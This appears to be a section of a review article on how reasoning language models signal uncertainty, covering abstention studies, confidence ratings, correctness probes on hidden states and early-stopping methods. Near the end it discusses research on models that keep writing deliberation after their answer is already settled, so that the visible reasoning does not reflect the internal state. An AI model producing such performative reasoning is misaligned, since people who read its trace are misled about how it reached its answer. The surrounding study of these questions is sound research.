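Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, argue that reasoning models often recognize that a question is flawed but fail to act on this. They tested models on competition mathematics problems made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a key fact or adding an impossible condition. The prompt told the models to write "I don't know" if a problem didn't give enough information.

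The models failed in two ways. In a *hallucinated answer*, the model invents the missing detail and solves the problem. In *cognitive fixation*, it never finishes, and often restates the same difficulty until it reaches the limit of 10,000 tokens. The results on 284 test problems were:

| Model | Correct abstention | Hallucinated answer | Cognitive fixation |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% |
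| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 36.9% | 25.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 16.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 17.9% | 27.8% |

Fixation was the more common failure in all five models. Doubt often led them to keep writing without answering or abstaining. On a second set made from simpler word problems, fixation was less common and most failures were hallucinated answers.

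Liu and colleagues tested whether the models had detected the flaw by cutting the failed traces short and asking for an immediate answer. They cut fixated traces at each "wait" and the others at paragraph breaks. More than half of the fixated traces produced "I don't know" when cut short. Some traces that had ended in a hallucinated answer did too, more often in larger models.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the measure appears to count a question if even one cut produces the right reply, and a fixated trace can contain many "waits". A model that replied "I don't know" at random after 3% of cuts would do so at least once in 60% of traces with 30 cuts.

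Because the reply could be random, the researchers also asked the models to explain why the question was unanswerable. The models often gave the correct reason. But the request implies that the question is flawed, so a correct explanation shows only that the model can find the flaw when told to look for one.

When traces were cut off at the same points, models that went on to fail answered "I don't know" less often than models that went on to abstain, and gave that answer lower probability when they did. The failing models seem to have had some doubt but too little to make them abstain, so saying they erred "knowingly" is too strong.

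### A probe for unanswerable questions

Liu and colleagues also trained a probe to predict from the hidden states whether a question was answerable. They used 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems, took 1,000 tokens from the trace of each, and averaged the probe's predictions over all the tokens written so far. The probe's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and exceeded 80% by the end for most models. Over full traces, the AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.94 on the competition problems and between 0.87 and 0.97 on the word problems.

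These results are good, but they don't show that the hidden states contain information missing from the text. By the end of a trace, the model may have written several times that a value is missing, and the hidden states will reflect that text. A classifier given only the text would be the natural comparison.

The researchers' proposed method uses the probe to check the trace at the end of each segment, for example at a "wait". If the estimated chance that the question is unanswerable passes a threshold (0.6 for the competition problems), the program inserts an instruction telling the model that the question may lack information, that it must not guess, and that it should output "I don't know" if its reasoning depends on anything unspecified. The program also pushes the model to stop reasoning early.

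On the competition problems, correct abstention rose to between 61% and 78%, depending on the model. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B improved the most, from 21.1% to 73.9%. Accuracy on answerable problems changed only slightly, by between +0.7 and −2.5 percentage points, and the models usually wrote far less on unanswerable ones. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave the correct reason for only 61.9% of the unanswerable problems, so some of its new abstentions were not well founded.

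Stopping early without the instruction was much less effective. It reduced fixation, but hallucinated answers became 6 to 14 points more common than with no intervention. A doubtful model that has to answer at once will often make something up. This is another reason to suspect that the forced answers in Kirichenko and colleagues' tests made reasoning models look more definite than they would have been otherwise.

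The researchers also tried triggering the instruction whenever the model replied "I don't know" when asked at a cut. On the competition problems, the probe produced more correct abstentions for all five models. On the word problems, using the model's reply worked slightly better than the probe for Qwen3-8B (91.3% against 87.3%), but accuracy on answerable problems was lower (90.0% against 93.7%). A model's replies when interrupted are therefore informative, but acting on them causes more false alarms than using the probe.

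### Declining questions that can be answered

To abstain sensibly on answerable questions, a model needs some estimate of whether it will answer correctly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use such an estimate by giving four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The prompts asked for a single number and none of the models wrote a reasoning trace in the usual sense, so there were no hedges to study.

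The experiment had four phases:

1. The model answered without the possibility of abstaining. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, then showed the model its answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence classes.
2. The same questions came with a fifth option for abstaining, and a warning that some might have no correct answer (all of them did).
3. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, the researchers raised or lowered confidence by adding a direction to the hidden states.
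4. The prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%.

In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. The probability it had assigned to its first-phase answer predicted whether it would abstain much better than the question's difficulty did. When that probability was 77% after calibration, GPT-4o was about equally likely to answer or abstain.

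The model's abstentions were still not very selective. It got 63.7% of questions right when it had to answer all of them, and 69.1% right when it could choose which to answer. If its answers stayed roughly the same between phases, it would have got about 60% of the declined questions right.

In the third phase, Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. The researchers attribute about two-thirds of this effect to probability moving from the abstention option to the real answers. But Gemma always chose the most probable option, so this shift is nearly the same as a change in its choice. The researchers also built the steering direction from the gap between the abstention and answer probabilities, so it may encode the preference for answering as much as any judgement about being right.

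In the fourth phase, GPT-4o abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but was too cautious. With a calibrated confidence of 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%. In the fitted model, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%.

The result that matters most here concerns elicited confidence. Kumaran and colleagues predicted abstention from several measures at once, using a regression of roughly this form:

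$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_V V + \beta_D D)$$

Here $C$ is the calibrated probability of the chosen option, $V$ is the elicited rating, $D$ is the difficulty of the question, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. $\beta_V$ would be about zero if the rating added no information beyond the token probability, but it was clearly different from zero in all four models, in the second and fourth phases. However, the rating was worse than the token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones.

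Two noisy measurements of one quantity will each improve a prediction made from the other, so this result doesn't have to mean that models have two kinds of confidence. The researchers found that Gemma's hidden states just before the answer predicted both measures, and concluded that each measure captures part of a richer internal signal.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

The second study asks what the rating measures if it predicts abstention well and correctness poorly. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence before they knew that abstaining would be possible. He then showed them their own answer and asked whether to give it to a user or to say "I don't know". The *decision–truth gap* compares how well the rating predicts the two outcomes:

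$$\Delta_{DT} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The gap was positive in all eight combinations of four non-reasoning models and two datasets for a rating chosen from ten verbal classes. Its median was +0.13, compared with only +0.02 for calibrated token probabilities.

As Kumaran points out, a positive gap does not show that the rating is anything more than a poor estimate of correctness. If a model always abstains when its rating is below 0.7, the rating predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, however poorly it estimates correctness.

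He therefore removed the part of the rating that token probability could predict and tested what remained. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49, about chance). This suggests that part of the rating is related to the model's willingness to stand by its answer but not to whether the answer is right. The argument depends on token probability capturing nearly all of the rating's evidence about correctness, which is plausible because token probability was the best predictor of correctness for these models.

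The reasoning models Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen3 235B and gpt-oss-120b showed the same gap. Across four benchmarks, it was positive in 15 of the 16 model-benchmark pairs, with a median of +0.16. Still, in every pair the models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by 5 to 26 percentage points, so their decisions weren't arbitrary.

The simpler explanation is harder to rule out here. Token probabilities were available in only seven of the 16 combinations, and in four of those the rating predicted correctness better than the token probabilities did. Removing what the rating shares with such a weak measure may leave much of the rating's evidence about correctness in place.

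These studies measure ratings given on request, so they don't show how informative an unprompted "maybe" in the trace is. But the reasoning models had their own trace in context both when they rated their confidence and when they decided whether to abstain, so a trace full of doubt could have lowered the rating and encouraged abstention. Testing this would require comparing the same answers with and without the hedges in the trace.

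The results also give context for Ghosh and colleagues' earlier finding that small models declined to answer many questions despite stating high confidence. A confidence rating can rank questions by how likely the model is to abstain without giving the right cut-off for any particular reward.

### An extra option can produce abstention

Giving a model the option to abstain can itself cause it to abstain. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on logic problems in which a conclusion was either true or false, then added "Unknown" as a third option. The models chose "Unknown" on 34.5% of the problems on average, and accuracy fell from 79.4% to 59.5%. Adding "Unknown" had little effect on multiple-choice questions with four real options.

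Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" or "Triangular" worked almost as well. One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". When asked why they had abstained, the models nearly always answered that the question was objectively unanswerable.

Ling and colleagues conclude that such abstention often looks like uncertainty without expressing it. Their evidence is that the models got about 66% of the declined problems right when the option to abstain was removed, compared with 50% for guessing.

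But the reported figures suggest that uncertainty played a considerable part. If the models answered 65.5% of the problems and got 59.5% of all problems right, about 91% of their answers were correct. They would have got only about 66% of the declined problems right. The extra option made them abstain far too often, but they mostly declined the harder problems.

A definite trace can also lead to an abstention, the reverse of the pattern in Kirichenko and colleagues' results, in which a doubtful trace can lead to a definite answer. A text classifier judged that 40.6% of the traces that ended in "Unknown" had reached the correct conclusion. However, it assigned a wrong label to another 37.4%, so this isn't strong evidence that the models usually had the right answer.

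An abstention rate is therefore a poor measure of how much a model doubts its answers unless the prompt stays fixed. The ranking may depend less on the prompt than the rate does. When Kumaran removed a cautionary sentence from his prompt, models abstained less often, but elicited confidence still predicted abstention better than correctness.

### Stopping the model when doubt dominates

Since models often voice doubt but continue anyway, a program could decide for them whether to abstain. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Before You Fail*, did this with four open-weight reasoning models on competition mathematics. All the problems have answers, but some are too hard for the model, which may then loop until it reaches its token limit.

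The researchers made separate lists of confident and uncertain expressions for each model, based on phrases it typically writes. The confident expressions include "So, no mistake" and "I think it's correct". The uncertain expressions include "I'm not 100% sure" and "my initial assumption is wrong", though the second reports a mistake more than it expresses doubt.

When confident expressions outnumbered uncertain ones in a trace, the final answer was right 80% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. When uncertain expressions outnumbered confident ones, the answer was always wrong. Pandey and colleagues found a much weaker link between doubt and wrong answers, with about three-quarters of the answers right when the trace contained a hedge. A single "maybe" was enough to count as a hedge in their result, whereas here uncertain expressions had to outnumber confident ones. The mix of easy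 and very hard problems probably also contributes to the difference.

To use the signal while the model is still writing, Zhang and colleagues track the density of both kinds of expression through the trace. Let $D_U(t)$ be the density of uncertain expressions at stage $t$ and $D_C(t)$ that of confident ones. Their best rule flags a question at stage $s$ if

$$P_{t \in (0,s)}\bigl(D_U(t) > D_C(t)\bigr) > \alpha_s,$$

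meaning that doubt has dominated in more than a fraction $\alpha_s$ of the stages so far. The program then stops the reasoning, tells the model that the question is beyond its abilities, and asks for a possible approach in fewer than five steps. The user gets a short sketch instead of a wrong answer.

A second version makes the prediction from the hidden state at the last token of the question, before any reasoning. The researchers caution that this version may partly detect how difficult the question is. They report that the two versions save 62.7% to 93.6% of tokens and largely preserve accuracy. The method loses right answers only when it stops an attempt that would have succeeded.

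The rule for expressions was accurate early in the trace for some models, as early as 2% of the way through for gpt-oss-20b. But that percentage can only be calculated once the trace is finished. A program monitoring a live trace would have to set its thresholds by the number of tokens written, because the first 500 tokens could turn out to be 2% of the reasoning or half of it. The early accuracy might not carry over to those thresholds.

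## Reading confidence from hidden states during the trace

Counts of doubtful expressions depend on how each model words its doubts. A probe reads the model's hidden states instead, so it can give an estimate at any token, even in a trace with no hedges, although what the estimate measures is less clear.

### How to build a correctness probe

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, built probes that estimate whether each answer in a trace is correct. (A different Zhang group used doubtful expressions to stop models early.) Zhang, Chen and colleagues split each trace at blank lines and started a new chunk at any paragraph containing "wait", "alternatively", "verify" or one of four similar expressions. Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted the answer in each chunk and compared it with the reference answer. The researchers merged any chunk without an answer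 into a neighbouring one.

If each sentence of the invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5 were its own paragraph, the result would be:

| End of the chunk | Answer | Label $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| "so the answer is 53" | 53 | 0 (wrong) |
| "That gives 53 − 6 = 47" | 47 | 1 (right) |
| "so the answer is 47" | 47 | 1 (right) |

The probe's input is the hidden state $h$ at the last token of the chunk, taken from the network's last layer. The simplest probe is

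$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}},$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that the answer is right. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to reduce the loss

$$-\bigl[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\bigr],$$

and leaves the language model itself unchanged. If the probe outputs 0.3 for the wrong answer 53, the loss is $-\log 0.7 \approx 0.36$. If it outputs 0.9, the loss is about 2.30. Because the two labels were rarely equally common, the researchers also weighted them differently.

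They also tried adding a layer of 16 or 32 units to the probe. Using a selection procedure that favoured small probes, they chose the linear version for 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. The test questions must be separate from the training questions, because chunks from one trace often repeat the same answer and a probe could learn to recognize the question.

The scores are harder to interpret because, in this design, the probe may partly detect whether the model is about to continue or finish. Most chunks end just before the model starts to reconsider, while the last one ends just before it stops, and the last layer's hidden state determines the probabilities of the next token.

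### Right and wrong answers within a trace

The tests covered QwQ-32B and five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The datasets were GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH, AIME and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUROC values were as follows, with the ECE in brackets:

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
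|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.80 (0.10) | 0.67 (0.07) |
| GSM8K | | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | |

These results are good, though slightly worse than the paper's summary, which reports every AUROC above 0.7 and every ECE below 0.1, while the detailed results include an ECE as high as 0.14. Probes generally did better on larger models, with an AUROC above 0.9 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME, but that value comes from only 104 answers to 25 questions. For QwQ on GSM8K, the probe was 83% accurate but classified almost every answer as correct, so it detected hardly any errors.

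A probe trained on GSM8K works about as well on MATH, and vice versa. On AIME it still ranks answers fairly well, but its probabilities are far too high, probably because it learned how often answers are right in its training data. More than 70% of this model's training answers on GSM8K and MATH were right, but the published precision and recall imply that only about 12% of its AIME test answers were. Probes trained on mathematics transfer poorly to logic.

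Transfer also varies by model. A probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.89 on GSM8K for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B but only 0.55 for QwQ. The appendix lists the same within-dataset scores for all five other models, apparently by mistake, so the gains and losses it reports for them are unreliable.

Zhang and colleagues found that a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, did much worse than one on R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They suggest that training on long traces strengthens the signal. But the chat model's probe had only one training example per question, at most 1,000 in total, while the reasoning model's probe had 6,259 chunks from its traces. This difference in training data could explain some of the gap.

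### Predicting correctness before the answer appears

The researchers also trained probes at the ends of paragraphs within a chunk, before the model had stated that chunk's answer. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, the probe's accuracy was about 65% at 10% of the way through the chunk, 69% at the halfway point, 74% at 95% and 79% at its best. Based on the published figures, about 70% of the test answers were right, so calling every answer right would have been about as accurate as using the probe at the halfway point. The AUROC, which would be 0.5 if every answer were called right, also increased towards the end of the chunk.

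Even here, the probe may be detecting whether an earlier answer was correct rather than predicting whether the next one will be. A chunk that starts with "Wait" usually follows an earlier answer, and Kang and colleagues found that more than 90% of reflections leave the answer unchanged. A probe that detects that the earlier answer is correct could therefore predict that the next one will be too. Testing only the first answer in each trace would remove this shortcut. Other researchers train probes to predict what the answer will be rather than whether it will be correct.

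### Stopping when the probe is confident

Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to cut traces short at the first answer whose estimated probability passed a threshold. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH:

| Rule | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never stop early | 88.6% | 0% |
| Stop at 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Stop at 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

The loss of 0.4 percentage points at the lower threshold is about two questions in 500. With a threshold of 0.80, accuracy was 87.4%, compared with about 82.5% for a rule that used a similar number of tokens but stopped after a fixed number of answers. So the probe helps decide when to stop, at least for this model and dataset.

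The researchers applied the rule to traces that Gemini had already split into answers. A live system would have to detect each answer itself, which would make the saving harder to achieve. The comparison also leaves out some rules that take little compute, such as stopping once the model has given the same answer twice. The evidence for the probe would be stronger if it also beat those rules.

### A probe for forecasts

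Calibration matters more for forecasts, where even a good answer is often uncertain. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studies Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to predict news events. A typical question is which court will hold a hearing, and most prompts include several news summaries. The model reasons, then gives an answer and a probability. The prompt states that the Brier score will determine the model's reward. Some of the researchers work for Eternis, which makes the model, and others for Goodfire, an interpretability company.

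Their probe combines the hidden states of the whole prompt and trace. If $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the states at one layer, the simplest method is to average them. The researchers preferred a *covariance probe*, which calculates

$$\phi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (L^\top x_i)(R^\top x_i)^\top,$$

where $L$ and $R$ are learned matrices that reduce each state to a short list of numbers. The result records which of these numbers tend to be large together, and a linear classifier turns it into a probability.

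They also trained probes on two other models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, which had no special training in forecasting:

| Model and questions | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis, held-out questions | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Eternis, Sky Sports questions | not given | not given | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Eternis, Al Jazeera questions | not given | 0.587 | 0.140 | 0.178 |
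| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

On held-out questions, the Eternis model was overconfident when it stated high probabilities. Forecasts with a stated probability of 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 only 44%. The probe's estimates were much closer to the observed frequencies. They were also better calibrated than the stated probabilities on the Sky Sports and Al Jazeera questions, which differ in theme and format from the training data, though both got worse on Al Jazeera.

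For the Eternis model, the title's claim about what forecasters "know but don't say" is too strong. The probe ranked forecasts no better than the stated probability did. It was better calibrated, but it had learned from thousands of resolved questions how often the model is right, and nobody had adjusted the stated probabilities in the same way. The stated probabilities have the same fault as score B in the earlier ten-answer example, which a fitted correction can fix. For the GLM models the probe also ranked forecasts better, although for GLM-4.7-Flash this advantage was no longer statistically clear after the researchers excluded traces that already contained the answer.

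Recalibration mattered in a separate test on competition mathematics. Sarfati and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-8B to state its confidence accurately, then recalibrated its stated confidence. The recalibrated confidence had an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143. They suggest training a model to state the probe's value, so that people who see only the answer would also have the estimate.

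Much of the forecasting signal was present before the reasoning began. A probe at the end of the prompt had an AUROC of about 0.76. Its reading is the same for all ten attempts at a question, so it cannot be used to distinguish good attempts from bad ones. It may partly reflect whether the news summaries contain the answer, because the model was right on 86% to 94% of questions when they did and on 26% to 33% when they didn't. In a 32-billion-parameter version of the model, the average elicited probability for each question was also nearly the same with and without reasoning (rank correlation 0.90).

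The researchers also removed one news summary at a time and checked what changed. In 107 of the 460 cases where the stated probability moved by more than 0.05, the trace changed no more than it would have by chance. The probe's estimate still moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those 107 cases. The researchers call the probe a "lie detector", but its input includes the prompt, so it could be responding directly to the missing summary rather than to a doubt the model left out of its trace.

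### Uncertainty directions built from stories

A direction for uncertainty doesn't have to come from examples of right and wrong answers. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, had language models write pairs of stories that share a setup but express opposite concepts, such as honesty about one's limits and overclaiming. They did this for 1,036 pairs of concepts, with 1,000 stories on each side. The vector for a pair is the difference between the average hidden states:

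$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{concept}} - \bar{h}_{\text{opposite}}$$

The cosine between $v$ and the hidden state at a token measures how strongly the concept is present there. When the concept is uncertainty, $-v$ is a latent confidence direction.

The researchers applied the vectors to Qwen3-8B's traces on 198 science questions from GPQA Diamond and on MATH-500. They divided each trace into 50 equal parts and averaged the readings. The readings for two uncertainty vectors started at similar levels in correct and incorrect traces. They stayed lower in correct traces and fell sharply near the end, but remained high throughout incorrect ones.

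This agrees with the probe results and has the advantage of using vectors built without correctness labels. It doesn't show how well the readings would identify a single wrong trace, since average curves can differ clearly even when individual traces overlap a lot. Question difficulty could also account for some of the gap.

The vectors may also respond to the wording of the trace. Scherbakov and colleagues built them from stories that express a concept, and checked them by finding chat messages and web pages that express the same concept. A trace ending in "I'm still not sure" would presumably get a high uncertainty reading because of those words. Incorrect traces also scored higher on a vector for honestly admitting not knowing, which fits this explanation. The researchers caution that a high reading can come from a related concept with a similar direction.

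### What the words already give away

A text-only classifier is the natural baseline for these probes, as it was for the earlier probe for unanswerable questions. Ghosh and colleagues compared their probes, which predict whether ten sampled answers will disagree, with a TF-IDF classifier. This classifier uses only the words of the question and gives more weight to those that are rare in other questions. The probe read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

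On factual questions, the probe typically reached an AUROC of 0.65 very early, often in the first or second layer. A TF-IDF baseline, which uses only the words of the question, matched or beat this early probe in 9 of 11 combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions about obscure subjects, the AUROC was 0.697 for the early probe and 0.788 for TF-IDF. The early signal may therefore come from surface features of the question, such as its topic.

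Probing deeper layers did help. At its best layer, the probe beat TF-IDF in all 11 combinations, and it reached 0.863 in the same example. Choosing the best of 21 depths slightly inflates the probe's results, since the researchers measured all of them on the same questions. TF-IDF was also much weaker on GSM8K, where it ranged from chance to 0.627, while the best probe layers ranged from 0.676 to 0.745. The audit is a good reason to compare probes with a text baseline, but it doesn't show that probes in general detect only features of the question.

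Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful comparison for full traces in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. They compared their probe with a classifier that used eleven text features, including the frequency of checking and backtracking sentences, the number and length of sentences, and the position of the final answer.

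The probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for the text classifier. The difference was statistically clear but smaller than the 0.05 the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for a real improvement. Adding the probe's score to the text features also improved the text classifier. Hidden states therefore contain some evidence that these features miss, but the features alone predict nearly as well as the probe. Zhang and colleagues did not report a comparison like this, so some of their probe's success could come from information that is plain in the text.

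### Finding the step that fails

A low estimate for the final answer doesn't tell anyone where the reasoning went wrong. To define the failing step, Subhnil and colleagues had the model continue each trace several times from various points. Let $V_t$ be the share of continuations from step $t$ that end in the right answer. The best value still to come, and the failing step, are

$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}, \qquad t_{\text{fail}} = \min\{t : V_t^* \le 0.1\}.$$

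Suppose the shares at steps 0 to 5 are 0.6, 0.5, 0.1, 0.4, 0 and 0. The share drops to 0.1 at step 2 but recovers to 0.4 at step 3, so the failing step is step 4. If the failing step is step 0, the problem was probably too hard for the model from the start. If no step qualifies, the attempt was a near miss and another one might well succeed.

In the larger model, the correctness probe gave a probability of at least 0.5 to 47% of near misses, all of which had wrong answers. It did the same for 81% of traces that became unrecoverable partway through. Perhaps a model's hidden states look much the same whether it has settled on a wrong answer or a right one. The probe was well calibrated overall, but only because most traces were correct.

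A second probe, trained on the shares $V_t$, reversed this pattern. Given a random unrecoverable trace and a random near miss, the correctness probe scored the unrecoverable trace higher 76% of the time, compared with 40% for the second probe. Both probes read hidden states from the same layers, but the result depends on how researchers train the probe, so "the model's internal confidence" is a misleading name for either score.

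None of the individual probes located the failing step better than a rule that used only the length of the trace. Failing steps tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through the trace in the smaller model and 75% in the larger one, so the rule picked a fixed late position. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two steps of the failing one, which is a generous margin because every step had at least 400 tokens. In the smaller model, a probe trained specifically to find the failing step did not beat the length rule in any of ten runs on 2,289 traces. The average of five such probes beat it under one of two training schemes, so the hidden states may contain a little information about where the failing step is.

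Better data could change this conclusion. The labels came from only 4 to 16 continuations per point, so many of the steps labeled as failing are probably mislabeled. In about half of the traces, the hidden state stored for the final step came from an earlier step. For now, a probe can help flag a doubtful answer but can't reliably locate the mistake behind it.

### Information that the model may not use

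Even a perfect probe would show only that the hidden state contains information about correctness, not that the model uses this information to choose its next words.

A probe can predict correctness from information that the model doesn't use. In a hypothetical network, the hidden state has two numbers. The first encodes the current answer and the second is larger on easy questions, but later layers use only the first. A probe with weights $w = (0, 1)$ would predict correctness quite well, because the model gets easy questions right more often. Yet setting the second number to zero would not change what the model writes. Researchers can only find out whether the model uses the information by changing the hidden state and watching the output.

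In a standard transformer, the last layer's output at a token affects only the probabilities of the next token. The model uses the outputs of earlier layers when it processes later tokens. The information that Zhang and colleagues decoded from the last layer can therefore influence the rest of the trace only through the next token. Earlier layers may well contain the same information in a form that the model uses at later tokens, but the probe didn't test this.

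They argue that models encode correctness but fail to exploit it, since the models keep reasoning after the probe is confident. That doesn't follow either. A model could use this information to decide whether to change its answer and still keep checking, because a reward for correct answers alone gives it no reason to save tokens. The early-stopping results show that a program can use the probe's score to save tokens, but not what the model does with the same information.

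According to Subhnil and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues (2026) shifted the hidden states of two ordinary chat models along the direction that a correctness probe had found, and accuracy didn't consistently improve. This suggests that the direction may predict correct answers without causing them.

### Token probabilities instead of hidden states

Researchers can also read confidence from the model's next-token probabilities, without a probe. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) measured three quantities at each token: the entropy of the next-token probabilities, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the token the model wrote, and how sensitive $p$ is to small changes in the model's parameters. They calculated the same quantities for the final answer at each point in the trace. For each of the six curves, they recorded the average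 early, midway and late in the trace, the slope, and how closely the curve follows a straight line. They then used logistic regression to predict correctness from these 30 numbers.

They tested the method on GSM8K and on ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems. The last column shows a rival score, Self-Certainty, which averages how far the probabilities at each token are from uniform:

| Model | Profile, GSM8K | Profile, ProntoQA | Self-Certainty, GSM8K |
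|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.783 | 0.799 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.758 | 0.550 | 0.566 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.807 | 0.519 | 0.689 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.786 | 0.672 | 0.703 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.727 | 0.657 | 0.728 |

The AUROC of 0.807 is the highest of ten results and comes from a very small, non-reasoning model. The same model was near chance on ProntoQA. For Qwen3, one of the two reasoning models in the table, the 30-number profile did no better than the simple average on GSM8K.

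Uncertainty was generally higher in traces that ended in a wrong answer, and it fell less steeply. (One passage in the paper's discussion describes the slope as steeper for wrong traces, but the detailed results support the opposite.) Using only the first 300 tokens gave an AUROC of up to 0.801 on GSM8K, though an ordinary model's whole solution to a grade-school problem may not be much longer than that.

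Token probabilities partly measure uncertainty about wording. A model may assign similar probabilities to "so" and "therefore" even when there is no uncertainty about the answer. In one pair of Qwen3 traces that Grünefeld and colleagues examined closely, the largest peaks in uncertainty came at the opening of the trace and at the "Final Answer" heading, which have nothing to do with the mathematics.

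A probe can use information in the hidden state that barely affects the next token, so it should predict correctness better than the probabilities of the response's tokens. Sarfati and colleagues found this advantage when they tested both methods on the same 580 attempts at competition mathematics problems. For the standard Qwen3-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for token probabilities. The gap was narrower for the version trained to state its confidence accurately, at 0.929 against 0.865. The researchers had switched off thinking mode and limited responses to 3,000 tokens, so the advantage might be different in long reasoning traces.

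## Words and hidden-state readings on the same trace

Hedges and probe scores can both go with errors and still disagree about a particular answer. To find out where they disagree, researchers have to measure both on the same output. Three combinations matter most to a reader:

| What the model writes | Internal signal | Risk for the reader |
|---|---|---|
| It deliberates or expresses doubt | The answer is already settled | Doubting an answer that the model won't change |
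| It sounds sure | A probe detects an error | Missing a mistake that the probe would flag |
| It sounds sure | Confidence is high, but the answer is wrong | Getting no warning from either signal |

### Deliberation after the answer is settled

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep deliberating after they have settled on an answer. They gave four-option questions to DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b. Some questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected question set that covers many subjects and mostly requires recall. The rest came from GPQA-Diamond, whose science questions usually take several steps of reasoning.

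At each point in a trace, the researchers tried to predict which option the model would eventually choose, right or wrong. They did this in three ways:

- An *attention probe* read the hidden states up to that point.
- Forced answering gave the probability of each option if the model had to answer at once.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace up to that point and named an option, or "N/A" if the text didn't yet favour one.

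An attention probe combines the hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_t$ of many tokens and learns which ones to give the most weight. In outline, it computes

$$a_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{q \cdot h_j}}, \qquad z = \sum_{i=1}^{t} a_i h_i,$$

where training sets the vector $q$, and a linear classifier then turns $z$ into a probability for each option. The pooling made a big difference. On R1's MMLU-Redux traces, the attention probe predicted the final option 88% of the time, averaged over all positions. A linear probe managed only 32%, barely above chance.

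On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the trace, while the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started low and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarized this by comparing how fast each method gained accuracy over the trace. The table gives the average difference in slope from the monitor, where 0 means that the two improved at the same rate:

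| Model | Questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Results on the two sets of questions differ sharply for R1 and much less for gpt-oss-120b. The researchers trained the probe only on MMLU-Redux, and it did worse on GPQA-Diamond, so poor transfer could have distorted its results there. But forced answering, which needs no training, shows the same pattern.

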